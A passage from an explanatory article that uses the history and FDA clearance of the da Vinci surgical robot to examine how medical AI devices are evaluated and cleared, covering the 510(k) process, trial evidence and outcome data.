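# What the spread of robotic surgery teaches about evaluating medical AI before clinical use

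## Surgical robots, medical AI and the evidence each needs

Robot-assisted surgery is keyhole surgery in which a surgeon at a console controls a machine that moves the instruments. Medical AI is software built by machine learning (fitting a program to large numbers of examples) that informs or carries out diagnosis, treatment or clinical documentation. The technologies have little in common, but hospitals bought surgical robots for years before randomized trials had compared robotic operations with the ones they replaced, and many AI products are now entering hospitals with about as little evidence on patient outcomes. Whether the robot's history is a fair guide to AI depends on the details of both, starting with what each technology does.

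### Open, laparoscopic and robot-assisted surgery

In open surgery, the surgeon makes a cut large enough to see the organ and work on it by hand. Laparoscopic surgery uses several small cuts instead. A camera goes through one and long, thin instruments go through the others, and the surgeon works the instruments by hand while watching a screen. Patients generally recover faster from the smaller wounds, but the work is awkward. Each instrument pivots where it passes through the skin, so its tip moves left when the hand moves right. The instruments are also straight, with no wrist-like joint.

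This hardly mattered for gallbladder removal, and the laparoscopic version took over within a few years. Prostate removal was harder, because the surgeon has to sew the bladder back onto the urethra deep in the pelvis, with every movement inverted. *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* (Shah, Bandari and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first nine published laparoscopic prostate removals took 9.4 hours on average.

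The da Vinci system, from the Californian company Intuitive Surgical, keeps the small cuts and the camera but puts the instruments on three or four mechanical arms, mounted on a cart at the bedside. The surgeon sits at a console, looks into a 3D viewer, and moves a pair of hand controls. A computer converts the surgeon's hand movements into movements of the instruments. It can filter out tremor and scale the motion down, so that a large movement of the hand becomes a small one at the instrument's tip. The instruments also bend near the tip, inside the body, roughly as a wrist does.

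The surgical robots used in hospitals do not plan operations or make cuts on their own. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the country, writes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device is "not actually a robot". Researchers have since had a robot complete a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still control operations in hospitals, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

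For most of its history, the da Vinci did not let surgeons feel the resistance of tissue. George, Brand and colleagues (2018) recount in *Origins of Robotic Surgery* that users of an early research prototype with this feature kept breaking their sutures and did better with it switched off. The newest model, the da Vinci 5, restores force feedback, and Intuitive (2026) announced European clearance for it in September.

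The research behind the machine was meant to let surgeons operate on wounded soldiers from a distance. Most of the dates here come from George and colleagues.

- 1987: At SRI, a research institute in California, a team under the engineer Philip Green begins work on a "telepresence" system for operating from a remote workstation. SRI's *Telerobotic surgery* gives the same starting date.
- 1989: Richard Satava, an army surgeon on the team, sees a video of a laparoscopic gallbladder removal and urges the group to turn from open to laparoscopic surgery.
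- 1992: Satava moves to the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which backs the project. The plan is to put the robotic arms in an armored vehicle and the surgeon in a field hospital.
- 1993: At an army exercise in Georgia, a surgeon in a tent works on pig intestines inside a mannequin 30 meters away.
- 1995: Intuitive Surgical starts up with a license to SRI's technology.
- March 1997: In Belgium, Jacques Himpens removes a 72-year-old woman's gallbladder with an Intuitive prototype called Mona.
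- 1997: The FDA clears the da Vinci, but only for viewing and for holding tissue aside.
- 1998: Surgeons in Mexico, Germany and France try the da Vinci on patients, and a heart center in Leipzig buys the first one.
- July 11, 2000: The FDA clears the system for cutting and sewing in laparoscopic operations, through the 510(k) route, which admits a device to the market as substantially equivalent to one already there.

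Surgical robotics moved away from long-distance operation as it developed. The FDA required a new submission for any design change that took the surgeon out of the patient's immediate vicinity, according to the clearance letter reproduced in Innolitics' *INTUITIVE SURGICAL ENDOSCOPIC INSTRUMENTS, INTUITIVE SURGICAL ENDOSCOPIC INSTRUMENT CONTROL SYSTEM* (2000). Surgeons did use a rival machine, ZEUS, to remove a gallbladder across the Atlantic in 2001, but telecommunications cost more than $1 million. In *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, Kelly (2026) describes companies that are still preparing for long-distance surgery to become a realistic option for more people.

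Intuitive also had not planned on prostate removal, the operation that established its robot. Its 1998 securities filing did not mention the procedure, Shah and colleagues note, but urologists were reporting robotic prostate operations by 2000, and the FDA cleared that use in May 2001. A device's main use can be one its designers never had in mind, which makes its value harder to judge in advance.

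### What medical AI covers

Medical AI products do very different jobs. Image-reading software looks for disease in scans and photographs. A typical program marks the areas of a mammogram that look like cancer. Risk prediction software estimates the chance of a future event. For example, a hospital system may use blood tests and vital signs to keep updating each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

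Note-writing software drafts the documents that take up much of a clinician's day. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a program that drafts a patient's discharge summary from the electronic record for a clinician to sign off.

Generative advice comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One example is AI Consult, a tool used in clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. It compares what the clinician types into the medical record with national guidelines and shows a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which the clinician can ignore. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. One clinical officer in Nairobi, named Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

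These jobs call for different checks. A biopsy can show whether the mark on the mammogram was right. A sepsis warning is harder to score because a good one may lead to treatment that prevents the event it predicted. A discharge summary has no single correct version, and advice helps a patient only if somebody acts on it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Claims that a device "works" can mean any of the following.

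- Does it work as built? The arms go where the controls send them, or the software receives the right data and shows its result in time.
- Is its output accurate? For AI this means that the diagnosis, risk estimate or note is correct. A robot's output is movement, so the nearest equivalent is whether a surgeon can cut and sew precisely with it.
- Does care with it improve patients' outcomes, such as survival or complications, compared with care without it?
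- Is it worth its cost, given what else the money and staff time could buy?

The instruments on Mona, the 1997 prototype of the da Vinci surgical robot, failed to engage about 20% of the time. The da Vinci's redesigned coupling fixed this basic fault, but a reliable coupling does not guarantee good stitching. The robot's wrist helped a lot with stitching, and urologists who had struggled with laparoscopic prostate removal found the robotic operation much easier to learn.

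A robot's precise stitching does not show whether the cancer will come back. The FDA states that its clearances for operations common in cancer patients, including prostate removal, rest on 30 days of follow-up, and that the robot's effect on survival and recurrence has not been established. Thirty days is long enough to catch bleeding or an infection, but prostate cancer can take years to return.

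Cost also needed separate evidence. In an early comparison from 2002, 63% of robotic patients went home within 24 hours and none of the open-surgery patients did. Shah and colleagues describe how that figure helped justify the robot's purchase price, on the theory that shorter stays would save a busy hospital enough to recover it. Later studies found the robotic operation more expensive even at busy hospitals, partly because each operation uses up $700 to $3,500 worth of instruments.

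AI Consult shows the same gaps between one answer and the next, and a single trial measured most of them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The tool worked inside the live medical record. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers who had the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis.

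Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not do measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool could therefore have cut the odds of failure by nearly half or raised them slightly.

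Part of the explanation may be that clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the reviewed red-alert cases. Another part is that many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, as the investigator Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Even a real gain in clinical reasoning may therefore barely change outcomes.

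The model cost four cents per patient, but the care that follows from its advice costs more. In Kenya, spending on antibiotics fell. But Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, summarizes a comparison across 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. By contrast, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose cheaper tests. Microsoft's cases were simulated, so the study did not measure patients' outcomes or real spending.

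A device can also be worth having without improving anyone's health. If note-writing software saves a doctor an hour a day and patients do no worse, a hospital may reasonably pay for it.

### How studies answer them

Njeri's story is encouraging, but nobody can know what would have happened to that child without the tool. Finding out what a device does requires comparing outcomes with and without it, and the main difficulty is making that comparison fair.

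A randomized trial assigns patients, clinicians or sites to the alternatives by chance. With enough of them, the groups will be similar in age, illness and other characteristics, including those nobody recorded, so a difference in results larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the treatment. Agweyu and colleagues randomized the 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because what a clinician learned from using the tool with one patient would affect how they treated the next. Trials that assign whole groups of patients together are called cluster-randomized.

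An observational study examines care as it was given. It can include far more patients than a trial, follow them for longer and detect rare harms that a trial would miss. Its weakness is selection bias, which arises when patients who get the new treatment differ from the start from those who don't. Suppose that 5% of fit patients and 20% of frail patients have complications, whichever operation they undergo. A surgeon uses the robot for 80 fit and 20 frail patients, and open surgery for 40 fit and 60 frail ones. The robot group has 8 complications per 100 patients and the open group 14, even though the robot made no difference. Researchers can adjust for frailty if they have measured it, but not for a surgeon's hunch about who will do well.

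The 2002 prostate comparison had this weakness because it did not randomly assign patients to robotic surgery. It also relied on a surrogate outcome, a quick measure that stands in for what matters to patients. Blood loss is a surrogate in surgery, and diagnostic accuracy is one in AI. Surrogates save time and money, and sometimes they predict patient outcomes well. But this should not be assumed, because in the Kenyan trial notes improved while the rate of treatment failure did not change.

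Many trials of new devices are designed to show only that the device is not much worse than the old treatment. In these non-inferiority trials, researchers decide in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the margin is 3 percentage points of extra complications. If the robot's complication rate is 1 point higher, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher, the robot passes because the whole interval is below the margin. If the interval had extended to 4 points higher, the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. A wide margin makes passing easy, and a pass is a weak argument for a device that costs more.

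A trial that looked for a benefit and found no significant difference has not shown non-inferiority, because a small trial can miss a real effect in either direction. Detecting modest effects on hospitalization or death in primary care may require more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham.

Some surgeons think the demand for trials is partly misplaced. *Global strategies for the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Tustumi, Bolm and colleagues, 2025) argues that by the time a trial of one robot ends, the manufacturer may have released the next, and that trials are poor at measuring benefits such as surgeon comfort. The concern about timing is reasonable, and it applies even more to AI. The Kenyan trial, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models had overtaken before the results came out. Still, a trial of an older robot is better evidence about cancer survival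 than 30 days of follow-up on a newer one. The paper also acknowledges that robots have yet to show clear clinical advantages over laparoscopy in several common operations, including gallbladder removal.

### Why compare AI with the robot

The surgical robot is a useful comparison partly because it has such a long record. Surgeons had operated on more than 20 million people with da Vinci systems by the end of 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026), and researchers can now check the early promises against trials. Like most medical AI, the robot is also a tool whose results depend on the person using it, so a hospital that tests the machine alone learns only part of what it needs to know. Medical AI today also has a familiar shortage of trials and patient outcome data. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient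 outcome data* that, of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorization, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death or readmission.

Copying software costs almost nothing, so an AI tool can reach thousands of hospitals without any of them buying a machine for a million dollars or more. The tool can also change after sale, so hospitals may be using a version that nobody tested. The da Vinci 5 surgical robot is starting to raise the same problem, with two software updates in a year according to Intuitive's *ISRG Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

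## How surgical robots were cleared as equivalent to older devices

The FDA cleared the da Vinci in July 2000 after finding it substantially equivalent, as a surgical tool, to older devices. That finding did not establish how patients would fare after each of the operations surgeons went on to perform with the robot. This gap has since led to official warnings and, in 2026, to a dispute over breast cancer surgery.

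### A 510(k) submission, step by step

The 510(k) route is named after the section of US law that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA before selling certain new devices. A submission goes roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer identifies the device's class. Class I devices carry the least risk (a tongue depressor, for example) and class III devices the most (a replacement heart valve). Most devices that take the 510(k) route are in class II. So is the da Vinci, under a regulation titled "Endoscope and accessories" that also covers cytology brushes and lubricating jelly.
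2. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, the older device to which it will compare the new one. The predicate can be the company's own previous model. It can also be a device that reached the market by comparison with something older still, in a chain that may go back to products on sale before May 28, 1976, when the modern device law came in.
3. The manufacturer shows that both devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. The indications for use are narrower and name particular patients, diseases or operations. The FDA can accept a new indication as part of the old intended use, and a lot depends on how readily it does so.
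4. The manufacturer sets out the technological differences. The FDA accepts them if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A motor-driven needle holder is a very different machine from a hand-held one, but a reviewer can ask the same things about both, such as whether it grips the needle and whether it damages tissue.
5. The manufacturer supplies test results. These may come entirely from the laboratory, because clinical data are not always necessary, as MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* notes. For a set of da Vinci instruments that the FDA cleared in March 2026, Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* lists tests of sterilization, electrical safety, software, cybersecurity and the force of the instruments' jaws, but no clinical data.
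6. The FDA decides. If it finds the devices substantially equivalent, the company can start selling. If not, the company has to submit better evidence or take another route.

### Premarket approval and De Novo

Premarket approval, the route for class III devices, does not rely on a predicate. The manufacturer has to give reasonable assurance, normally with clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective for its stated use. A 510(k) reviewer, by contrast, can accept a device because it is about as good as an older one, even if nobody ever tested the older one thoroughly.

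The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and writes rules for it, called special controls. Later devices can use the first one as a predicate.

In February 2024, the FDA granted a De Novo request for MIRA, a small surgical robot from Virtual Incision. Under the special controls, which Innolitics reproduces, the manufacturer may supply the robot only to facilities that run a training program for it and ensure that users have completed the program. The label must summarize the clinical testing and state that the device has not been evaluated for cancer outcomes, unless the FDA agrees to change that statement.

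The da Vinci's label calls for "trained physicians", but the endoscope regulation that covers it does not make a training program a condition of sale. Another, newer robot for keyhole surgery came under stricter written rules because the FDA treated it as a new kind of device, whereas it had treated the da Vinci as a version of an older one.

### From one clearance to more than 150

The FDA cleared the da Vinci through the 510(k) process in July 2000, so the legal test was equivalence to an older device. That was the test even if, as some secondary accounts say, Intuitive first applied for premarket approval and the FDA later handled the application as a 510(k).

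The company did supply clinical data. The FDA's clearance announcement described a comparison of robotic and ordinary laparoscopic surgery in patients who needed a gallbladder removal or an operation for acid reflux. Safety was similar, and the robotic operations took longer. Within a year, the FDA had also cleared the robot for prostate removal, which is usually done to treat cancer, although neither operation in the comparison was a cancer treatment.

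The robot could be cleared as equivalent to older devices because its stated purpose is so general. Its official name is an "endoscopic instrument control system", and its intended use is to help surgeons control instruments accurately. Surgeons already had scissors, forceps and needle holders for keyhole surgery, and the robot was a new way to move them.

Each new model could then use an earlier da Vinci as its predicate. The FDA cleared the Si model in February 2009, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098)*, and the Xi and X models followed. *K252069 da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098)*, in a public database of 510(k) decisions, counts 156 clearances for Intuitive between 1997 and 2026. RegDataLab's *510(k) K252675* gives a total of 199. Many of these were for instruments, accessories or software rather than whole robots.

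Safety can decline gradually over a long series of 510(k) comparisons without any single comparison showing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model causes one more complication per 100 operations than the model before it. Laboratory tests would not reveal that difference, and a short clinical study would probably miss it. After five such steps, the newest model would cause five more complications per 100 operations than the first, even though each model had been cleared as equivalent to the one before it. There is no sign that this happened with the da Vinci, whose later models fixed many faults of the early ones, but the comparisons would not necessarily have detected it if it had.

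A company can also add operations to a machine's label without changing the machine. One example is the da Vinci SP, which passes its camera and instruments through a single opening. The table draws on the summary that the FDA (2025) published with its mastectomy decision and on a clearance letter from two weeks earlier that Innolitics reproduces. The first two digits of each submission number give the year of the submission.

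| Submission | Use |
|---|---|
| K173906 | Urologic surgery |
| K182371 | Throat surgery through the mouth |
| K240502 | Chest surgery |
| K242318 | Colorectal surgery |
| K243714 | Removal of rectal growths through the anus |
| K252069 | Gallbladder removal, groin hernia repair, appendectomy |
| K252675 | Nipple-sparing mastectomy |

The last two submissions changed only the label. The predicate for the mastectomy submission was the SP itself, in the version the FDA had cleared for rectal surgery.

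### How a cleared tool can leave operations untested

The labels of the da Vinci Xi and X carry a precaution that, with one recent exception, the evidence for the operations they list did not include cancer outcomes such as survival and recurrence, or "treatment of the patient's underlying disease/condition". By that wording, the evidence for a hernia repair need not show that the hernia stays repaired.

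Clearing a tool on these terms is defensible. Scalpel manufacturers are not expected to run a trial of every operation that involves cutting. Surgeons choose the operation and the instruments, and they can legally use a cleared device for operations not on its label. If the FDA required long-term outcome data for each use, it would be regulating surgery more than devices.

The scalpel comparison does not hold when the tool changes the operation. In a robotic nipple-sparing mastectomy, the surgeon works through an opening of three to four centimeters instead of ten to fifteen. The camera may show the tissue better than the surgeon's own eyes would, but the surgeon may also leave more tissue behind in places that are hard to reach, and some of that tissue could be cancerous. Laboratory tests of the instruments cannot show which effect is larger.

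The FDA has struggled for years to distinguish general use from specific indications. This was one topic at its 2015 workshop on surgical robots, according to FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed guidance on "General/Specific Intended Use" among the documents the agency planned to issue.

### Prostate removal: survival data after two decades

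In March 2024 Intuitive asked the FDA to exempt prostate removal from the precaution for the Xi and X robots, and the agency agreed 67 days later. The evidence in the submission, K240723, was a retrospective cohort study, which uses existing records to compare groups of past patients. The submission involved no laboratory tests and no change to either robot.

According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the study used insurance claims for 24,350 American men who had their prostates removed between July 2007 and December 2014. Of these, 18,949 had robotic surgery and 5,401 had open surgery. The researchers used each man's age, other illnesses, year of surgery and similar information to estimate his chance of having robotic surgery. They then compared men with similar chances, a technique called propensity score stratification.

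Five years after surgery, 96.1% of the robotic group and 95.7% of the open group were alive. After adjustment, survival was 0.20 percentage points higher in the robotic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 points lower to 0.86 points higher. Robotic surgery easily met the study's non-inferiority margin of 2 points. That margin was generous, because about 4.3% of the open group had died and a loss of 2 points would have meant nearly 50% more deaths. But the interval ruled out a loss of more than about half a point, so the result was much stronger than the margin required.

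The larger doubt is whether the groups were alike before surgery. The level of PSA, a blood marker that helps show how advanced a prostate cancer is, was missing for 76% of the robotic patients and 81% of the others. The researchers also did not balance the groups on tumor grade or stage. If surgeons tended to choose open surgery for more dangerous cancers, the adjustment could not fully correct for it.

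One result may reflect such a problem. At seven years the robotic group was 1.09 points ahead, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Robotic surgery may have saved lives, but it is at least as likely that the patients who had it were already healthier, or that one of the six time points showed a difference by chance.

The FDA did check for one kind of bias. Insurance records miss some deaths, which would bias the comparison if they missed more in one group than in the other. The agency calculated that the difference in missed deaths would have to exceed 28% to overturn the main result, and it saw no sign of any difference. This is a useful check on the death counts, but it does not address whether the men in the two groups had equally serious cancers.

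Survival is also an imprecise measure of how well surgery controls prostate cancer, since many men with the disease die of something else. A cancer can return and require radiation or hormone treatment without shortening the patient's life within ten years. The study did not measure recurrence, so the new precaution says only that prostate removal "was evaluated for overall survival".

The label change also rests on the assumption that results with earlier models hold for later ones. Intuitive did not submit the X model to the FDA until 2017, so none of the men in the main analysis could have had surgery with it. It submitted the Xi in 2013, near the end of the study period. The assumption is plausible for machines this similar, but other 510(k) clearances rely on the same assumption of equivalence.

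Even so, the study is much better than the label's previous evidence because it followed thousands of men for years and measured an outcome that matters to them.

### Mastectomy: a clearance in the middle of a trial

A nipple-sparing mastectomy removes the breast tissue but keeps the nipple and most of the skin. Women have it to treat early breast cancer, or to prevent cancer if their risk is high.

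The FDA used to warn against robotic mastectomy outside a study. In February 2019, after a randomized trial found worse survival with keyhole than with open surgery for cervical cancer, it cautioned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or for preventing or treating cancer. It repeated the caution about mastectomy in August 2021. It also stressed that studies of such uses need an investigational device exemption, which is permission to test a device on patients for a use the FDA has not cleared. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices*, a law firm's account of one of the warnings, the agency also urged research institutions, professional societies and manufacturers, among others, to set up patient registries. In 2024 the FDA removed both cautions from its website without explanation, according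 to Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon's *Citizen Petition* (2026).

A randomized trial using the da Vinci SP began in August 2023 under an investigational device exemption, with 23 surgeons at 14 US hospitals. In August 2025, while the trial was still enrolling, Intuitive asked the FDA to add nipple-sparing mastectomy to the SP's label. The FDA agreed on December 15.

In its summary for the submission, the company argued that earlier tests of the SP's software, electrical safety and sterilization still applied because the device had not changed. It also reported that a surgeon had used the SP to perform the operation on both breasts of a cadaver, through a single incision on each side. The summary included results for the first 53 patients in the trial, shown below.

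| | Robotic | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 26 | 27 |
| Breasts | 46 | 48 |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 1 | 6 |
| Average mastectomy time per breast | 128 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Breasts with cancer at or near the edge of the removed tissue | 4 | 5 |

Surgeons did not have to convert any of the robotic operations to open surgery. Intuitive concluded that the robotic operation was comparable to the open one and that it raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

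This is more evidence than many 510(k) submissions contain, and the comparison was randomized. The evidence is reassuring about short-term safety. All the serious adverse events were complications that required another operation, and most were in the open-surgery group. But the trial counted complications for only 42 days, and clean edges on the removed tissue are only a surrogate for cancer control.

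The SP's label is also broader than the trial. Women could take part only if they had a body mass index under 30, a C cup or smaller, and a tumor at least 10 millimeters from the nipple, but the indication statement includes none of these limits.

In February 2026, a patient safety group, Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety, petitioned the FDA to remove mastectomy from the label until long-term data show that the robotic operation controls cancer as well as open surgery does. Noorchashm and colleagues, who signed the petition as the group's officers, also asked the agency to restore the two cautions, publish new guidance and investigate how it had reached its decision.

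They make three main arguments. First, short-term results do not reliably predict recurrence or survival, as the FDA itself had cautioned. Second, no new data had resolved the agency's earlier concerns. Third, by clearing the device in the middle of a trial, the FDA exposed patients to it outside the protections of a study and gave companies less reason to finish such trials.

The third argument soon gained support. The American Society of Breast Surgeons' *Robotic Reboot* (2026) presents results for all 74 patients and reports that the trial stopped short of its planned enrollment because of the clearance. Serious adverse events occurred in 3 of the 37 patients who had robotic surgery and 8 of the 37 who had open surgery. Robotic mastectomies took 142 minutes on average, against 84 for open surgery. The only statistically significant differences in surgical results were the robot's longer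 operating times and lower blood loss.

The lead investigator, Katherine Kopkash, said that the robotic operations had improved patients' satisfaction. Satisfaction scores were higher in the robotic group at six months, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kopkash also pointed to smaller, better-hidden scars and less strain on surgeons, who often work in painful positions during the open operation. These are good reasons to want the robot, provided that it controls cancer as well as open surgery does.

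No patient in either group had a recurrence by the time of the report, and the investigators will follow them for five years. The follow-up is worthwhile, but 74 patients are too few to determine whether recurrence rates differ between the two types of surgery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cancer returns within five years in 4% of women after open surgery and 8% after robotic surgery. With 37 patients in each group, that would mean one or two recurrences after open surgery and about three after robotic surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Full enrollment would have helped, but because the trial was designed to compare complications at 42 days, it would probably still have been too small.

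The petition is weaker on the law. It states that the FDA can rescind a clearance if evidence shows fraud or other misconduct in the original decision, but it presents no such evidence. It notes that William Maisel, Intuitive's senior medical officer, used to direct the FDA office that oversees device reviews, but offers no evidence that he influenced the decision. The requests for a label change or a new warning are legally stronger, because the FDA has wide powers over both.

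Congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026) lists the petition as open, with no public comments. Intuitive's published defense is still the one in its submission.

### The 2026 draft guidance

In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what submissions for surgical robots should include. It appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device center, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA had authorized more than 50 robotic systems by then.

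Much of the draft concerns engineering, such as the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of the instrument's position, and cybersecurity. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that it also covers clinical data, labeling and training. Medmarc describes the draft's advice on testing as recommendations, which apply to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. The draft excludes robots that act autonomously and those with the surgeon outside the operating room, which the FDA discussed separately at a workshop in December.

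Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they usually follow it because it describes what reviewers will look for. The FDA may also ask for less in the final version. AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, urged the agency in November to make the document more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. Other comments came from industry and patient groups. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* describes requests to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation. Surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

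### Whether equivalence is enough

At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, reviewed the 510(k) route. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the route could not reliably test safety and effectiveness, because it relied on comparison with predicates and many of the early predicates had never been properly evaluated. The committee recommended that the FDA stop trying to repair the route and design a replacement, with stronger monitoring of devices after sale.

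The FDA kept the route and has tried to tighten it. In September 2023 it published draft guidance on how to choose predicate devices, when to supply clinical data and what evidence to submit for implants (Citeline, *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents*). The agency still listed the clinical data document among its planned work for fiscal 2026.

Defenders of the 510(k) say that devices improve in small steps and that patients benefit when those steps are quick. The da Vinci instruments from March 2026, for example, have a redesigned cleaning system and a longer working life, and laboratory tests can check both. If Intuitive had needed a clinical trial for each of its 150 or more clearances, many useful changes would have come late or not at all, and new competitors would have found it harder to enter the market.

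This defense is convincing for changes to the machine but much less so for new operations. The SP was unchanged when the FDA cleared it for mastectomy. The quick decision let Intuitive market it for cancer surgery before anyone knew the recurrence rate. As a result, some women will get a smaller scar sooner and take on a risk that nobody has measured.

The FDA could clear a device quickly and require further study after sale, instead of waiting for a ten-year trial. The petitioners request this as a fallback if the mastectomy clearance stands. A registry that recorded recurrences in every robotic mastectomy patient would not be randomized, but it could include far more than 74 women. Without such a requirement, evidence on survival can take many years to reach a device's label. The FDA cleared the da Vinci for prostate removal in May 2001, and the label first reflected such evidence in May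 2024.

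## How medical AI reaches the market

Most of the medical AI that the FDA reviews enters the US market through 510(k) clearance, the same route the da Vinci surgical robot took. Much other medical AI never goes to the FDA, because the law does not treat it as a device or because nobody sells it. US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", under an executive order cited in an FDA notice.

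### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. In *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, Laurent (2026) sorted the entries by submission number on September 5, 2026.

| Route | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

The 510(k) share was also 96% at the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, where hospitals already had many digital images for training software.

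The total counts authorizations, so a product can appear several times if its manufacturer returns with new versions or uses. One review that Laurent cites found 736 different devices among 1,016 authorizations. The list also misses some devices, because the FDA compiles it by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries.

The FDA authorized 33 AI devices between 1995 and 2015, and never more than six in a year. It authorized 86 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Twelve of these went through the Special 510(k) pathway, a faster review for changes to a manufacturer's own device. Some of the changes were substantial, adding new outputs or new groups of patients.

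### What evidence the public can see

A device can receive 510(k) clearance with good clinical data or with none, so clearance alone does not show how well the device was tested. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public documents for all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not mention whether there had been one for the other 180.

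The documents gave the design of only 246 of the 505 studies. Of these, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized trials. A retrospective study of AI usually runs the software on stored scans or records whose correct answers are already known. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but no clinician acts on the output, so the study cannot show whether care improves.

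The documents also lacked detail about patients. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave results by sex and 117 by age. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of AI devices' indication statements do not mention patients' ages and that only 4.4% of the devices are labeled for children. A children's hospital may therefore struggle to find out whether a product was tested on children.

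Manufacturers give the FDA more information than the agency publishes, so a study missing from the public documents may still have been done. But hospitals have to choose products without seeing the confidential files.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Companies sponsored the trials for 32 of those 34 devices, and for 28 the main measure was accuracy or another surrogate. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of all the devices but only three of the trials.

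The figure of 34 is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so they would have missed any trial that started after clearance. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomized studies in a smaller set of devices. Even if the true number were three times as high, more than 90% of the devices would have no registered trial.

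Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. If software removes noise from a scan, radiologists can compare the images before and after to see whether any detail was lost. The lack of trials matters most for software that changes who gets treated, and the headline figure includes both kinds.

Some evidence suggests that devices with a published study cause fewer problems later. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 2.6% of devices with a reported study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. But devices that included hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and after the researchers adjusted for such differences, chance could still explain the link between missing study information and recalls.

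### How the task changes along a chain of predicates

An AI device's predicate does not have to use AI. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) states that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if the usual conditions are met. About a third of the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route descend from devices without AI. For example, software that outlines an organ on a scan can descend from a program in which a technician drew the outline by hand. Both serve the same purpose, but the newer software makes a judgment that the technician used to make.

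The task can also shift between one AI device and the next. One short chain began with software for stroke.

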